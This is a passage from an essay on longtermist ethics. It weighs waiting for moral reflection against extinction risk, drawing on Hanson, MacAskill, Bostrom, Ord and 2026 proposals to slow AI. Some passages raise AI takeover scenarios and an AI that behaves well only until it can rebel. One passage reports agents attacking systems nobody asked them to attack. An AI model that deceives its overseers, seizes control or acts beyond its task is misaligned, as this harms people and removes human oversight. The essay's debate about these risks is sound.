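One good answer to all this, which Stocker considers, is that the reflection could be short. By the estimates he uses, all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, and a computer the size of a planet could do 10⁴² in a second. It could repeat all of human thought in a millionth of a second. If moral inquiry is limited by computing power, people might get their answer in days, and nobody would have to police the galaxy for 10,000 years. Stocker replies that people would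 still have to agree on the machine's design and get safely through the period in which they built it. Different designs might also give different answers, just as different idealisation procedures might.

### Hanson's case against the long reflection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that enforcement is a much larger problem. His main argument, quoted in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that most irreversible change comes from millions of people making small choices that happen to point the same way. Within a few decades, the result is so widespread that reversing it would be enormously expensive. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding them all would be hard now. A ban on irreversible change would have to interfere with ordinary life everywhere, whereas a treaty against nuclear war only has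 to stop a few unusual acts. Hanson thinks that only a very strong world government could enforce such a ban.

Hanson also fears that the long reflection wouldn't end. People who had grown up in a static world of moral debate might come to think it the right way to live. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and the reflection would itself become a lock-in. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

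Defenders in the discussion answered that the alternatives were worse. One feared that AI might destroy humanity, or that competition between edited copies of human minds would remove most of what people value now. The same defender pointed out that most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly, so a static world may suit people better than Hanson thinks.

Another said that Hanson simply wants different things. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by emulated human brains, or "ems", and most readers find it bleak. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that this world contains much that he values, probably more than today's does. He preferred even an unregulated age of ems to an eternal long reflection, and he wasn't confident that the rules people adopted after reflecting would improve matters. So the dispute about whether to wait is partly about values, and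 people would have to settle it before the waiting began.

Hanson's argument is strongest against a plan to prevent *all* irreversible change. Ord and MacAskill care most about choices that would determine the whole future, such as who settles other stars, and people could allow many smaller changes. But small changes can add up to a large one, as they did in Hanson's example, so someone would still have to decide which changes to prevent.

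### Whether thinking needs a moving world

Halting physical progress might also make people worse at moral reasoning. A hunting tribe with badly mistaken beliefs about animals goes hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. A society that had stopped growing and no longer faced serious dangers would have fewer such corrections, so beliefs could spread because they were fun to hold or showed loyalty to a group. Politics might also suffer. When total wealth is fixed, one person can gain only if another loses, and people who want a larger share have a strong incentive to argue that they morally deserve it.

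It isn't obvious that practical success teaches anyone ethics, since a conquering army may understand metallurgy better than its victims without understanding justice any better. But engineering and trade reward people who follow an argument to an unwelcome conclusion, and those people may carry the habit into ethics. Some moral questions also depend on experience. For example, people learned much about the value of personal freedom by seeing what happened when societies granted it.

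This objection applies mainly to a version of the long reflection that bans economic growth, and MacAskill doesn't propose such a ban. In *What We Owe the Future* he wants a wide variety of cultures to try different ways of living, with fairly free migration between them, because where people move is some evidence of which society is better. This evidence can be misleading. Suppose one society raises many children and a slightly more pleasant one raises none, and young adults keep moving from the first to the second. The childless society will look better, although it couldn't exist without the other. MacAskill also suggests that international rules might stop any country from becoming too populous. Under such rules, the most attractive countries would be the first to close their borders.

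People could instead reflect while the economy and perhaps even space settlement continue. They would still correct their views in response to a changing world, but they would lose the protection against early lock-in, which was the reason for waiting.

### Could a Cultural Revolution become permanent?

In 1966, Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, in which young Red Guards publicly humiliated teachers, officials and often their own elders for disloyalty. It lasted about ten years. In a 2019 online discussion, a participant whose father had lived through it said such episodes had made him pessimistic about what humanity would gain by waiting to build superintelligent AI. He had once assumed that philosophers would gradually make progress during the delay and perhaps converge on the truth. He now thought that moral opinion changes suddenly and unstably, partly because people compete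 to show how virtuous they are.

Another participant was more hopeful, because he thought that much of the trend towards liberal values would happen wherever humans grew rich. He expected people to ban meat from animals once artificial meat was cheap and tasty, though he was less sure that they would ever care about the suffering of wild animals. A new Cultural Revolution could occur, but he expected the longer trend to resume afterwards. (Jackson and Medvedev's survey results give this view only partial support, since growing wealth went with very different changes in different regions.)

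The first participant replied that a temporary episode would be enough. A movement sure of its own virtue might abandon the wait and build a superintelligent AI with its values, even at some risk to everyone's safety. Other inventions made during the wait could also keep the episode from fading. The second participant agreed this was plausible but doubted that anything like a long reflection would happen.

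The exchange shows why long-run trends are only limited reassurance. If one such episode occurred each century, and each had a 1 per cent chance of making its values permanent, the chance of avoiding this for 10,000 years would be 37 per cent, as calculated earlier. This would be true even if opinion recovered from every episode whose values did not become permanent.

### Selection among values

Humanity's values can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1 per cent of people belong to a group that has slightly larger families or saves slightly more than everyone else, so that the ratio of its size or wealth to theirs rises by 0.1 per cent a year. The group would have less than 3 per cent of the total after 1,000 years, about 60 per cent after 5,000 years, and about 99.5 per cent after 10,000 years. A survey at that point would show that nearly all of humanity had converged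 without persuasion.

Like the patient savers, the group might have excellent values or terrible ones. It might have grown because its members feared outsiders or forbade their children to leave. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that faster growth or higher fertility doesn't make a society morally better. In space, eagerness to expand could be the most advantageous trait, because the first settlers may keep what they take.

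AI could weaken this kind of selection. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that most values would do about equally well in competition if every group could cheaply build equally capable AIs that shared its goals. An AI that cared only about music could run a factory or an army as well as one that cared only about conquest. But each group would then tend to keep roughly its initial share of power, so the initial distribution would matter more. People could also still differ in how much they save or how soon they launch, because those choices follow from their values.

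Preventing selection altogether requires limiting births, savings or expansion, or continually redistributing what the faster-growing groups gain. Each policy needs an enforcer, which again raises Hanson's worries about a world government.

### Agreements with an end date

Hanson's exception for limited areas and limited times suggests a smaller plan than a general pause. Governments could agree on a few bans, each with an expiry date, such as a 50-year ban on sending settlers beyond the solar system.

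AI could make such promises easier to trust. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes two countries that each verify that the other's military and police AIs will obey a treaty. Without this check, neither could be sure that the other's robots weren't secretly loyal to one side. He notes that such treaties needn't last forever, and that both countries might want one to avoid a war.

If the ban lapses on its end date unless everyone renews it, any one country can end it by refusing. If it instead continues until everyone agrees to stop, any one country can make it permanent, which is the veto that Hanson feared. A majority vote avoids both problems but may give a powerful minority a reason to break the treaty. Countries would also prepare for the end date. A country that expected to be strongest in year 50 would oppose renewal, and its rivals might break the treaty in year 49.

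A temporary agreement can also lead to a permanent one. The inspectors and surveillance that enforce a 50-year ban would be very useful to a government that wanted to stay in power for another 100 years, as in MacAskill's account of escape velocity. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a more hopeful version, in which people first make society stable in a few ways and make their values permanent only as they become more confident in them. The two versions might look the same for the first few decades.

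### Viatopia

MacAskill now has in mind a waystation called viatopia, which he defines in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as an intermediate state of society that is "on track for a near-best future". Viatopia is less specific about waiting than the long reflection, which is only one form it could take. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but can tell that a good education will help, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to see where they are.

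He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, and their descendants have usually been appalled by the choice. People who follow what the writer Kevin Kelly called "protopianism" solve the most urgent problem and then move to the next. MacAskill sees much to like in this, but he thinks AI will create many huge problems at once, and people can't rank them without some idea of where they are going. People who only solved problems one by one wouldn't know, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

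Rawls listed "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever their other goals are. MacAskill suggests that societies have similar needs. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid wars and to trade. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect, and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win. The institutions that support these conditions should also be hard to overturn.

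Most of this list would appeal to people with very different values, which is its main advantage over a utopia. But some items conflict. Institutions that are hard to overturn rule out any future that requires overturning them. Keeping risk low may require surveillance that makes people afraid to question accepted views. Nobody yet knows how to arrange a debate about population ethics so that the better argument wins, because philosophers disagree about which argument is better.

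The members of a viatopia would also find it hard to tell that they lived in one. MacAskill's definition requires a society to be on course for a near-best future, but its members wouldn't know what that future was. They could check that they were rich, safe and free to argue. But if there is no easy eutopia, many societies with all three features will still fall short of a near-best future, perhaps by drifting into comfortable mediocrity.

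Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, reports that MacAskill leaves several large questions open, including how widely to spread power, whether AIs and future generations should have some of it, and when people should make the major decisions. MacAskill offers the 1787 convention that wrote the United States Constitution as a model, because it set up a way of making decisions that left room for experiment instead of fixing the results.

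The convention, for example, fixed a process that favored slave states. The Constitution counted three fifths of the enslaved population when it allotted seats in Congress, which gave those states extra votes on every later question, including slavery. It also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Congress's ban took effect on the first day allowed. The three-fifths rule had no end date, and it lasted until the Civil War and the amendments that followed.

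## Weighing better values against the risk of extinction

Someone can expect humanity's eventual consensus to be disappointing and still prefer to wait for it, because the faster alternatives may be more dangerous. Suppose a small group of people believe they already know what a good future would contain. They could argue their case to everyone else and probably end up with a compromise they find mediocre. Or they could race to build the most powerful technology and use it to decide the future themselves. If racing makes extinction more likely, they have to decide how much extra risk to accept for a better chance of realizing their values.

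Anyone considering racing also has to allow for the possibility that somebody else might win, or that they might be wrong about what is good. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that the winner's values lead to the best feasible future, and that otherwise the result is worth 1 per cent as much. The expected value of racing is then about 6 per cent of the value of the best future. A consensus worth 8 per cent would disappoint an ideal theorist but would still be better than racing, even before accounting for the risk of extinction.

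### What a delay costs

Waiting has a cost too, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives this loses. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the figure would be about 10²⁹. (Writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, but the encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* suggests reserving it for the cost of delay.)

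Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to favour the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay settling them by only years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, 1 per cent of their value is worth ten million years of use. Bostrom therefore calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

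By the same arithmetic, a 10,000-year reflection would reduce the future's value by one part in 100,000. It would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than about 0.001 percentage points. Even a million-year reflection would need to raise that chance by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Bostrom assumes that future lives will be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption because any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide decent conditions. But a life worth living may be far from the best possible life. If there is no easy eutopia, people could avoid extinction, fill the supercluster and still miss most of what they could have achieved. However, Bostrom's definition of existential risk, like Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, covers more than extinction, so a bad enough consensus would count if nobody could ever change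 it.

### Survival first

In *The Precipice*, Ord advises humanity to secure its survival before working out its final goals. This advice depends on extinction being permanent, unlike most other mistakes. People who survive with poor values may improve them later.

How much this matters depends on whether people can still change the consensus. Suppose humanity adopts a consensus worth 10 per cent of the best feasible future, and has a 1 per cent chance each century of replacing it with one worth 80 per cent, which it then keeps. The probability that it makes this change within 10,000 years is about 63 per cent, so the expected value at that point is about 54 per cent of the best feasible future. If the first consensus is permanent, the expected value stays at 10 per cent. Survival is better than extinction in both cases, but it is worth over five times as much when people can still change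 the consensus.

Someone who follows Ord's advice should therefore care about more than how many people survive. A world government that prevented every catastrophe by forbidding dissent would keep people alive but would remove much of the reason for putting survival first.

### Slower AI and the balance of power

Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply similar reasoning to the speed of AI progress. They compare scenarios by how long AI takes to go from roughly matching humans to far exceeding them in almost everything. This takes months, weeks or even days in a fast takeoff, and years or decades in a slow one. A slow takeoff can begin early, so hoping for one is different from hoping that advanced AI arrives late.

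Some writers give three reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. Safety researchers now have to guess what kind of system they will face, and their work could be several times more valuable once they know. The public would also see the danger coming, which might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as before. And competitors would have time to catch up, so several groups would probably have advanced AI instead of one.

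Cotton-Barratt and Ord are unsure whether it is good overall for several groups to have advanced AI. This would probably keep the balance of power closer to the existing one for a while, giving people more time to make the future safe. It would also make the world less vulnerable to a single system that failed or that behaved well only until it was strong enough to rebel.

According to a summary of a more detailed discussion, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a developer who is one year behind stays about one year behind if progress is steady, but if progress suddenly accelerates, the lead could grow to the equivalent of many years. Ord also thinks gradual progress would make agreement between the United States and China more likely, because people could see the danger in existing systems instead of extrapolating.

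This argument concerns safety and has little bearing on whose values would prevail. The existing balance of power includes dictatorships, very unequal wealth and no representation for animals or future people. Preserving it would keep more moral views in the negotiations than a single winner would, which helps with moral trade but would not make any of those views more accurate.

A preference for slow takeoff also has odd implications. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss AI modelled on the human brain, which safety researchers have disliked because it would be hard to understand. That might also make it harder for the AI to redesign itself, which could slow takeoff, so they suggest that people should perhaps prefer this kind of AI. Although they want a slow takeoff, they think safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, because fewer people would have time to help if takeoff were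 fast.

### Survival multiplied by value

To compare survival with better values, one needs to put them on the same scale. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, do this by splitting the expected value of the future into two factors:

expected value ≈ *S* × *F*

*S*, for Surviving, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an event that leaves the future almost worthless. *F*, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

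Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow path has a 90 per cent chance of survival and a fast path has an 80 per cent chance. The slow path is better if 0.9 times the value of its surviving futures is more than 0.8 times the value of the fast path's. Dividing 0.8 by 0.9 gives 0.89, so the slow path wins unless its surviving futures are worth less than 89 per cent as much as the fast path's. The result changes a great deal with other numbers:

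| Assumption | Slow path: *S* × *F* | Fast path: *S* × *F* | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lead to equally good values | 90% × 10% = 9% | 80% × 10% = 8% | Slow |
| Consensus makes values slightly worse | 90% × 9% = 8.1% | 80% × 10% = 8% | Slow, barely |
| Consensus halves the value | 90% × 5% = 4.5% | 80% × 10% = 8% | Fast |
| The same, but the fast path is very dangerous | 90% × 5% = 4.5% | 40% × 10% = 4% | Slow |
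| More time also improves values | 90% × 15% = 13.5% | 80% × 10% = 8% | Slow, easily |

When both paths are fairly safe, a higher chance of survival can't make up for much worse values. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 100 per cent increases expected value by only a quarter, whereas raising the value of the future from 5 per cent of the best possible to 100 per cent makes it twenty times as good. Much therefore depends on whether extra time makes values better or worse, and the evidence from surveys, experiments and history leaves this uncertain.

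The model also depends on what counts as survival. In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), the published version of the same paper, a future is "near-0" if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of extinction's. On a linear view of value, even a happy society that stayed in the Milky Way forever would fall far below that threshold. If humanity committed itself to such a society this century, that would count as a failure to survive in the model. Someone who uses "survival" in the ordinary sense should put this outcome under *F*.

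### If surviving futures are worth 5 to 10 per cent

MacAskill has changed his estimate of *F* more than once. According to the Forethought essay on convergence, he thought in *What We Owe the Future* that the expected value of a surviving future was less than 1 per cent of its potential. Some arguments about convergence and trade later moved his estimate closer to 10 per cent, and further analysis lowered it to 5–10 per cent. These are personal judgements, and a tenfold change within a few years suggests how uncertain they are.

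If the latest estimate is right, poor values are a bigger problem than extinction. For illustration, *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) takes the chance of survival, *S*, as 80 per cent and the value of the future if we survive, *F*, as 10 per cent of the best feasible. Removing the whole risk to survival would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Raising *F* to 100 per cent would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much value as removing every risk to survival.

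But nobody knows how to raise *F* to 100 per cent, and a large problem isn't always one that people can do much about. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and concludes only that work on values is in the same range of importance as work on survival. Survival is also one of the easier goals to build a consensus around, because nearly everyone has a selfish reason to avoid extinction, while few people care how anyone uses distant galaxies. The supplement estimates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed them all.

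MacAskill and Trammell add that humanity may most need saving in worlds that would not do very well afterwards. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The average *F* is 10 per cent. But if you learn you have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance you live in the badly run world, since catastrophes are nineteen times as likely there. The expected value of *F* is then only 1.9 per cent.

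This reduces the value of a last-minute rescue more than the value of a slow, cooperative path. In the same example, turning the badly run world into the well-run one would raise *S* × *F* thirtyfold, from 0.62 to 18.6 per cent. Slowing down could raise both factors if it gave people time to build better institutions.

MacAskill's low estimate of *F* therefore does not lead him to recommend haste. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists slowing the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, as one way to keep humanity's options open. It also recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Someone who accepted the same estimate but thought delay mostly entrenched bad values could recommend moving faster.

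### If AI systems inherit the future

Some utilitarian critics reject the assumption, common among supporters of delay, that an AI takeover would be a near-total loss. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave Earth without a civilisation, but AI systems that replaced humanity could still settle the galaxies and might live well there. If so, Bostrom's reasoning about lost lives doesn't show that preventing a takeover is worth a long delay. The critics suspect that many supporters of delay care about the human species for its own sake and present this preference as impartial concern for welfare.

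The model can accommodate this objection by giving AI civilisation a separate value. Suppose that takeover is the only danger, that a slow path reduces its probability from 20 to 10 per cent, and that a human future is worth 10. If an AI future is worth 0, slowing down adds 1 to the expected value. If it is worth 8, slowing down adds only 0.2, and if it is worth 12, slowing down subtracts 0.2. A low estimate of *F* strengthens the objection, because AI successors would not have to do very well to match what humanity would probably achieve.

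Defenders of delay answer that nobody has shown AI successors would do even that well. They might not be conscious, and they might not care about anything humans value. The critics reply that, for all we know, AI civilisation could also be better than ours. I don't think the uncertainty is evenly balanced. Humans already know that they are conscious and that some of their lives go well, and if only a narrow range of futures is good, minds with arbitrary goals will probably not bring one about. The critics have a stronger case if good arguments tend to persuade humans and AI systems alike, as in the broadest of MacAskill and Moorhouse's three scenarios.

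An AI takeover might also be worse than extinction. MacAskill and Trammell point out that if AI systems filled the universe with worthless structures, they could displace aliens who would have used the same resources well.

Human survival could have a negative value too, if human futures contained enough suffering. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Magnus Vinding argues that reducing suffering deserves special priority. On such a view, keeping humans in control is worth a delay only if it would lead to less suffering than AI control. That isn't obvious, since humans created factory farming, and a prosperous human civilisation could spread it or mistreat digital minds. AI systems might avoid these practices or create worse ones.

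The answer may depend on how heavily suffering counts. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill mentions a draft estimate that suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. A future with 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering would be worth 90 − 40 = 50 at a weight of four, but 90 − 100 = −10 at a weight of ten. MacAskill and Trammell explicitly assume that *F* is positive when they argue for raising *S*, so anyone who expects the consensus to lead to a future with negative value would want to improve that future before making survival more likely.

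### The people who are alive now

Apart from any loss of distant galaxies, delay also harms people who are alive now. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people has to balance safety against speed, because those people may die of old age before advanced technology can help them. He returned to this tradeoff in Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares humanity, which loses about 170,000 people every day, to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have risky surgery now or wait for a better surgeon.

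His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

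One reader objected that this would appeal mainly to people who would accept a deal that killed 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live longer. The reply was that the calculation concerns life expectancy and doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable. Most people also don't value a very long life in proportion to its length. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

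His later calculations let people wait while AI becomes safer. A small example shows the method. Suppose everyone has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, and the risk from launching AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by 30 per cent of its current level each year:

| Years of waiting | Risk from launching | Chance that a person alive today lives to the launch and survives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% |
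| 1 | 14% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 86.0% |

The best wait is three years, because after that more people would die while waiting than the safety work would save. In most of Bostrom's models, the best wait is between no time and several years, or longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In many of them, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, since researchers can learn most from the actual system. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case for a slow takeoff also depends on having time once researchers know what they are dealing with.

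People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a faster launch and may not live through a delay, so giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens Bostrom's recommended wait. Medical progress could lengthen it. He calculates that if people expected ageing-related decline to slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would harm them no more than waiting less than ten years does now.

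Bostrom warns that attempts to pause AI development could also backfire. If governments pause too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move research into secret military programmes. If computers kept improving during the pause, AI progress could be dangerously fast afterwards.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusions are narrower. He explains in a preface to the forum version that he had also planned to analyse the risk to future generations, but left it out because the paper was already too long. A reply in another copy of the discussion, evidently also his, says that he would not argue that concern for existing people alone is the correct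 moral view, though it may be one part of a better view. The paper shows that people alive today can lose a great deal from delay, but not that their interests outweigh everyone else's.

### An extra year or 10,000

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI is advancing much faster because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and he cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety work. It would also give the public more time to deliberate about how to use AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Elon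 Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the call.

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed laws that would include a speed limit, under which a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

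On 1 December, Lifland (2026) welcomed this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but argued that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful developers can make the risks very small.

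All these proposals are short compared with a long reflection:

| Proposal | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Waiting period for new models, as Lifland estimates its effect | About 2 to 5 months |
| Amodei's hope in September 2026 | 1 to 2 years |
| Bostrom's models for people alive today | Mostly from nothing to several years |
| Lifland's recommendation | Many years |
| Ord's long reflection | Centuries or more |
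| MacAskill's early suggestions | 10,000 to a million years |

A two-year slowdown in AI development might give researchers enough time to fix a dangerous flaw in an AI system, but it may be too short for much moral progress. Philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020 had hardly changed their moral views. AI could speed up moral inquiry, though people would first need reason to trust it. A short slowdown could still help a 10,000-year reflection by preventing a catastrophe before the reflection began.

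Safety alone might not justify waiting 10,000 years, even for someone who counts every future life equally. In the example where the risk falls by 30 per cent a year, suppose that each year of delay loses one billionth of the future's value and there are no other dangers. The best wait is then about 50 years, because after that the remaining risk is too small to justify another year's delay. If the risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait would be about 1,400 years. To justify a much longer wait, someone would have to expect people's values to keep improving after AI was safe.

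The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland also involves a choice between survival and values. Amodei wants to slow down without letting authoritarian states take the lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China, because he thinks safety requires many years and the United States' lead is much shorter than that. Such a deal might give China's government more influence over the future than an American victory would, which many Americans would see as a drawback. But if the deal raised the chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent, it would be worth making unless it reduced the value of a future in which humanity survives by more than about 11 per cent.
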